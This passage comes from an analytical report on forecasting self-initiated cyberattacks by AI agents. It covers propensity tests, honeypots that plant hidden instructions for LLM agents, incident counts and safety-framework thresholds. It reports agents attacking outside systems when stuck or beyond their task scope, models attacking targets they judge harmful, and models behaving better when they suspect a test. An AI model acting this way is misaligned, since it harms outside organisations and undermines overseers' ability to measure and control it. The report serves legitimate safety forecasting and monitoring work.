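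The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as prompts in real use. Nobody had a test in which a fictional company shared a name with a real one, or in which an agent cut off its own target. If a situation is missing from the test, measuring the other situations more accurately doesn't help. Companies could reduce this problem by drawing their tests from records of real use, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but those records won't cover the new jobs that customers keep giving agents.

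Going from AISI's 122 runs to a billion also means extrapolating by a factor of about eight million, whereas Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across a factor of a thousand at most. They think longer extrapolations should work, but had no way to check. The method extrapolates to more uses of the same model, so it cannot predict how the next model will behave.

Testing agents this way is also expensive. A tester has to repeat each situation many times to estimate a small probability, and one run can last for hours. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest network cost $168, so running 1,000 situations 100 times each would cost about $17 million at that price. Office tasks would be much cheaper, but 100 repeats of a situation would still usually miss an event that happens once in 50,000 runs.

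Testers can save money by starting near the point where things go wrong. The chance of an attempt then splits into two parts:

chance of an attempt = share of runs that get stuck × chance of an attempt once stuck

Developers could use their ordinary records to estimate the share of runs that get stuck, then continue those runs in a simulation to estimate how often a stuck model attempts an attack. Two AISI studies show roughly how this might work. In AISI's simulated challenges, which began after a long period of failure, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. In the live test, it acted against outsiders in 21% of runs. If the two measures were comparable, about 35% of the live runs would have gotten stuck (21% divided by 60%). They aren't fully comparable, because the live test counted milder actions and the simulations may have changed how the model behaved.

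A simpler option is to search for prompts that make a model misbehave. This can show that an attack is possible, but it doesn't estimate how often attacks would happen. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can also find failures that would never occur in practice and miss ones that would.

### Why capability alone gives no date

The trend in hacking skill is not enough to forecast the year in which agents will begin attacking for reasons unrelated to their tasks. In the formula, skill affects only the chance that an attempt succeeds. If agents never attempt a self-initiated attack, the expected number of successful attacks is zero however skilled they become, and once nearly every attempt succeeds, more skill adds almost nothing.

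Suppose agents would break into 100 million outside systems a year if they tried on every run, and that this number doubles every six months as skill and use both grow. The date of the first expected self-initiated attack then depends on how often agents try:

| Chance of a self-initiated attempt per run | Time until one success a year is expected |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | Now |
| 1 in 10 billion | 3.3 years |
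| 1 in 1 trillion | 6.6 years |
| Zero | Never |

No case has been documented so far, which is consistent with every row if such attacks can go unnoticed for a while. The rate will also change. A 200-fold change, like the one between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, would move the date almost four years earlier or later, and better measurements of the doubling time would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

There is very little direct evidence about how agents behave when they have nothing pressing to do. The six agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran for two weeks, or 84 agent-days, and rarely did anything on their own initiative. By the 3/N approximation, this rules out only rates above about one attack per 28 agent-days. Nobody expected a rate that high, because no company would release an agent that attacked strangers once a month.

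A forecaster who wants a number anyway could estimate one from the time that has passed without an event. If every possible rate seems equally plausible at the start, and nothing has happened in T years, the chance of at least one event in the next t years is t / (T + t). Counting from the beginning of 2025, when attacks run largely by agents were about to appear, gives a one in three chance for 2027. Counting from the beginning of 2023 gives one in five. Counting runs instead of years, and assuming that 2027 will have as many as all earlier years together, gives one in two. The answer depends mostly on the chosen start date, and assuming that high rates are as plausible as low ones raises all three figures. The third 2027 question also requires strict proof, which would lower the chance of a "yes" further.

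## Indicators of a shift from directed to undirected attacks

A forecast that depends mostly on its start date needs better inputs. Indicators, measurements that change before the event itself, could supply them.

An indicator must change early enough to give warning, and testers must be able to measure it the same way each time, so that a different result means the models have changed. It should also distinguish self-initiated attacks from persistence on a task, which is harder to do. Mythos 5, for example, tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's simulated challenges. Testers can't tell from that figure whether the model attacks only when it is stuck on a task or would soon attack without one.

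Forecasters can put a number on how much a reading tells them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the reading if the shift is near / chance of the reading if it is not)

Suppose a forecaster gives self-initiated attacks in 2027 a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. An indicator reading that is equally likely whether or not the shift is near leaves the forecast at 10%. A reading that is four times as likely when the shift is near as when it is not raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%.

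The table lists ten candidates. Its thresholds are rough judgements, because there are no documented self-initiated attacks to calibrate them against.

| Indicator | Latest value | Reading that should raise a forecast | Kind of attack it helps forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope attacks on solvable tasks | Some in AISI's live test; rate unknown | Over 1% of runs on tasks the model usually solves | Out-of-scope |
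| Attacks on a target stated to be real | Mythos 5: 25 of 25 runs; Claude Opus 5.5: none | Over 5% of runs in which a new model plans the attack itself | Out-of-scope |
| Attacks during non-security work | No severe case in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts | One severe case in a similar search | Out-of-scope |
| Gap between judgement and behaviour | Found in six of seven models | A wider gap in newer models (less certainty, not a higher rate) | Out-of-scope |
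| Activity after a task ends or outside any task | No attack in 84 agent-days | One attack on a decoy that other testers can reproduce | Self-initiated |
| Success against defended networks | No published result against defenders who respond | Success in half of runs | All |
| Unaided target choice | No known test of current models | Better results than a simple scan for weak systems | Delegated |
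| Cost per compromise | About $168 on a network without active defenders | Under $20 on the same network | Delegated |
| Agents with open internet access | No known public count | Ten times as many agent-hours | Out-of-scope and self-initiated |
| Open-weight models without safeguards | 6–7 months behind the best closed models | One solves Zero Energy | Delegated |

### Measuring propensity

Nearly every out-of-scope attack so far began after the agent got stuck, so attacks by agents that are making progress would be a real change. Testers could run two versions of each exercise that differ only in whether the permitted route works. If a model attacks outsiders in 30% of the blocked runs and 0.1% of the open ones, the obstacle causes most of the attacks. If the two rates are close, the model attacks whether or not it is blocked. The model may still get stuck on a task that the testers can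 solve, so they should use only tasks that the same model usually completes. Even then, an agent might attack because that is quicker than the permitted route, and that attack would still serve the task.

Researchers can test whether a model will attack knowingly by telling it that its target is real. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in AISI's experiments with edited summaries, ten models continued the attack in 42% of 2,250 runs. This rate is too high to use as a forecast, because the models inherited an attack already under way. A better test would be to tell the model at the start that outside systems are real, and count only attacks it plans itself.

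OpenAI ran a related test with honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attackers. It gave models difficult tasks and watched whether they went after prohibited systems. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the honeypots in 56% of runs without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra stayed within its task. The ranking was reversed in AISI's simulated challenges, with 7% for Sol and 32% for Astra. Because the ranking can depend on the test, forecasters need several tests, each repeated on every new model.

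There is much less evidence about non-security work, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only hacking challenges. Testers could give agents ordinary tasks, such as fetching an invoice, put another organisation's login page in the way, and count attempts to break in. Developers can also search their records of real use for such attempts. That search can find few attempts simply because most routine tasks never meet a barrier, so developers should also report how many runs met one.

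Testers can measure the gap between a model's judgement and behaviour as AISI did, by comparing its answers about an attack with its actions from the same point. If the model calls the attack harmful in a share j of answers and attacks in a share b of runs, its answers and actions conflict in at least j + b − 1 of cases. For example, if j is 90% and b is 60%, they conflict in at least half of cases. A large gap should make a forecaster less certain. A small gap can also be a bad sign, because there is no gap when a model carries out an attack it considers acceptable.

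The only propensity indicator that bears directly on self-initiated attacks is what agents do after a task ends or when they have no task. Testers could let agents finish their work, then leave them running in a realistic simulation of the internet with decoy targets within reach. By the 3/N rule, they would need 30,000 agent-days without an attack to show that the rate is below one in 10,000 agent-days. A thousand agents could accumulate that many in a month, and idle agents should be fairly cheap to run.

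This test can produce false alarms. Some software wakes an agent with a prompt to check whether anything needs doing, which is a kind of instruction, and a program that the agent started earlier may keep running after the task ends. Testers should remove both the prompt and the program, then check whether the attack happens again.

### When models recognise the test

Test awareness is the main threat to all five propensity indicators. If each generation of models gets better at recognising tests, measured attack rates will fall even when the models are just as likely to attack real people. In AISI's challenges, the newer Claude models attacked less but also suspected a test more often.

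Suspicion reduces the number of runs that carry any information. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects an alignment test, and it suspects one in a share s of N runs. The number of runs that say anything about its behaviour elsewhere is then:

informative runs = N × (1 − s)

Claude Opus 5.5 delivered no attack in 300 runs, which at face value suggests an attack rate of at most about 1%. If it had suspected a test in a hypothetical 90% of those runs, only the other 30 would be informative, and the upper limit would be about 10%.

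Testers can report, next to every attack rate, how often the model suspected it was being tested, but models don't always write down what they suspect. Testers can also make their simulations harder to recognise by building them from records of real work. OpenAI has begun to do this with traffic from its internal coding agents, according to a system card that Järviniemi and colleagues cite.

Developers could also place decoys where agents do real work. A model would have less evidence that it was being tested there, because nearly everything around it would be real. Models might eventually learn that such decoys exist and avoid anything that looks too easy to break into. That would make the measurement unreliable, although it would also protect some real systems.

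If forecasters still suspect that a model recognized a test, they can use a cautious upper limit instead of the measured rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, allows this for sandbagging, which is when a model behaves differently in a test than in real use. The same rule would suit attack rates. Under this rule, a rise in a propensity indicator should also move a forecast more than an equal fall, because a model's awareness that its alignment is being tested can easily explain the fall but not the rise.

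### Capability and opportunity

Testing agents against defended networks would help forecast all kinds of attack, because it would help estimate how many attempts succeed. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances. For example, if an attack takes 32 steps, as on AISI's first range, and defenders have a 2% chance of stopping it at each step, the attacker gets through 52% of the time (0.98³²). If defenders have a 5% chance at each step, that falls to 19%. Tests with active defenders could still mislead, because staff who know about a test are more alert than a real company's staff outside working hours.

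Researchers could test whether an agent can choose targets unaided by simulating several hundred companies, giving the agent only a criminal goal, and comparing its proceeds with those of a program that attacks every company with a known security flaw. An agent that did better would be ready for attacks in which a person sets the goal and leaves the choice of target to the agent. The test would not show whether the agent would ever choose a victim without being asked.

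The cost of a compromise depends on failures as well as successes:

cost per compromise = cost of an attempt / chance of success

The $168 in the table is the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, and every completed run succeeded. If only one attempt in 20 succeeded against real companies, each compromise would cost $3,360 on average. Criminals could also pay far less by running their agents on stolen accounts. Cost matters less for unprompted attacks, because an agent doesn't pay for its own computing time.

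The most useful measure of opportunity would be the hours that agents spend with open internet access and nobody approving their steps. The number of users is a poor substitute because many people never let a model act on its own. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that agents present digital identifiers when they deal with power companies and other critical infrastructure, which would provide some of this data. Criminals would avoid or fake the identifiers, but an agent that sorts invoices for an honest company would normally carry one, so identifiers may work better for unprompted attacks than for directed ones.

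The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is easier to track, but it measures only skill. Removing a model's safeguards may also change how often it attacks without being asked, so testers should run propensity tests on the versions without safeguards that people download.

### Decoy servers on the open internet

Decoy servers can record some of what AI agents are already doing outside tests. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, has run such servers since 2024. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes the first version, a deliberately weak server that accepts remote logins. Its replies contain hidden instructions meant for language models. Ordinary attack scripts ignore these instructions, but an AI agent may follow them, so the researchers flag any attacker that does as a potential agent. They then use response speed to distinguish agents from people typing by hand.

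In a trial of a few weeks, the server recorded 800,000 hacking attempts and six potential agents. By December 2025, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Palisade Research's public dashboard for the project, showed a total of 16.6 million interactions, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 detections came from seven network addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

Potential agents made about one in 133,000 attempts during the trial and about one in 1.2 million overall. This share can fall even if agents don't attack less often, because ordinary scripts produce nearly all the traffic and their activity can surge. The detector also misses agents that ignore hidden instructions, which developers try to train their models to do, so the count could stay flat while the number of attacking agents grew. Even so, a jump from a few detections a year to hundreds would be hard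 to explain without a real increase in attacks by agents.

Decoys also can't show why an agent attacked them, because an agent sent by a gang could leave the same traces as one that strayed from a task such as processing invoices. If the agent ran on its developer's computers, the developer could distinguish the two cases by matching the time and address of the attack to the agent's transcript. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange where model developers, cloud companies and others would pool such signals, partly because attackers already spread their work across several companies' models. They also want organizations that already run decoys to start collecting data on agents.

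Decoys inside a developer's own network avoid much of this problem, because the developer has the transcripts. Anthropic (2026) lists honeypots, including fake model weights, among the security plans it published in October 2024. If an agent broke into one during routine work, the developer would get an early warning without harm to anyone outside.

### What incident counts leave out

Incident databases collect cases that have already become public. The number of cases depends on much more than how often agents attack:

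reported incidents = runs × incidents per run × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose the number of incidents listed in a database triples, from four one year to 12 the next. If agents completed ten times as many runs in the second year, the rate per run fell by 70%. If the number of runs stayed the same but developers noticed 30% of incidents instead of 10%, the rate did not change.

Something like this happened in 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The cluster of reports between July and September therefore partly reflects when companies started looking.

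Incident records typically omit the number of runs, so readers can't tell how often unsanctioned actions occur. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* lists the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test but doesn't mention that AISI carried out 122 runs. The database also groups incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one reported, so a hundred similar attacks could appear as a single entry.

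Developers' disclosures usually contain more detail, but companies decide what to look for and what to publish. By September 2026 OpenAI had published notices on three incidents and nine further reports of misaligned behaviour, according to the list that Järviniemi and colleagues cite. A company that publishes more reports than its rival may have worse models or may be more open. Outsiders sometimes find cases themselves. The same list includes a September report by the research group Transluce on early rogue agent activity and hacking attempts that it found on urlquery.net, a site that scans web addresses for threats.

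OpenAI could now publish the share of its monitored runs that involve a confirmed attempt to reach an outside system. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes monitoring that covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. OpenAI should therefore know how many runs it monitored and how many involved such an attempt. Publishing both numbers every quarter, separately for hacking tests and other work, would help forecasters more than a longer list of incidents. OpenAI would also have to say when it changed the detectors, because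 a more sensitive detector raises the count.

### Cyber thresholds in safety frameworks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a framework that links thresholds for dangerous capabilities to precautions. A model crossing a threshold is a public, dated event, so these thresholds seem to be ready-made indicators. The comparison below uses OpenAI's framework from April 2025, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* from April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from July 2026.

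| Company | Threshold for hacking | Where propensity comes in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. "Critical": does so at the highest level without human help | Two research categories, on sandbagging and on undermining safeguards |
| Google | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Risk assessments for misalignment and automated AI research |
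| Anthropic | The main thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | Published risk reports, and evidence that models lack a tendency to deceive or sabotage |

OpenAI and Google base their hacking thresholds on capability. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Somebody still supplies the goal in the second case, so a model that never attacked anyone without being asked could meet the threshold.

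Two of OpenAI's other research categories come closer to unprompted attacks. One covers carrying out long operations, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". The other covers models that copy themselves, gather resources and commit crimes, whether on instruction or on their own initiative. OpenAI defines both as abilities, so a test for them would show whether a model could act alone, not how often it does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal obligations, also lists loss of control as a risk.

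Google uses propensity more explicitly. It tracks whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. Google can still accept the risk from a model that reaches that level if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities, but it does not specify a rate or a test for deciding this. Anthropic promises to describe its models' propensities in its risk reports, but its policy addresses only sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely. An agent that broke into a supplier's website would fall far below that threshold.

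OpenAI's thresholds gave no warning of the attack on Hugging Face. When the agents broke in on 11 July 2026, OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which had played no part in the attack (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and released the model two days later with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

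In response to the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It also promised to revise the framework. It did not say how often a model would have to attack outside systems before training stopped.
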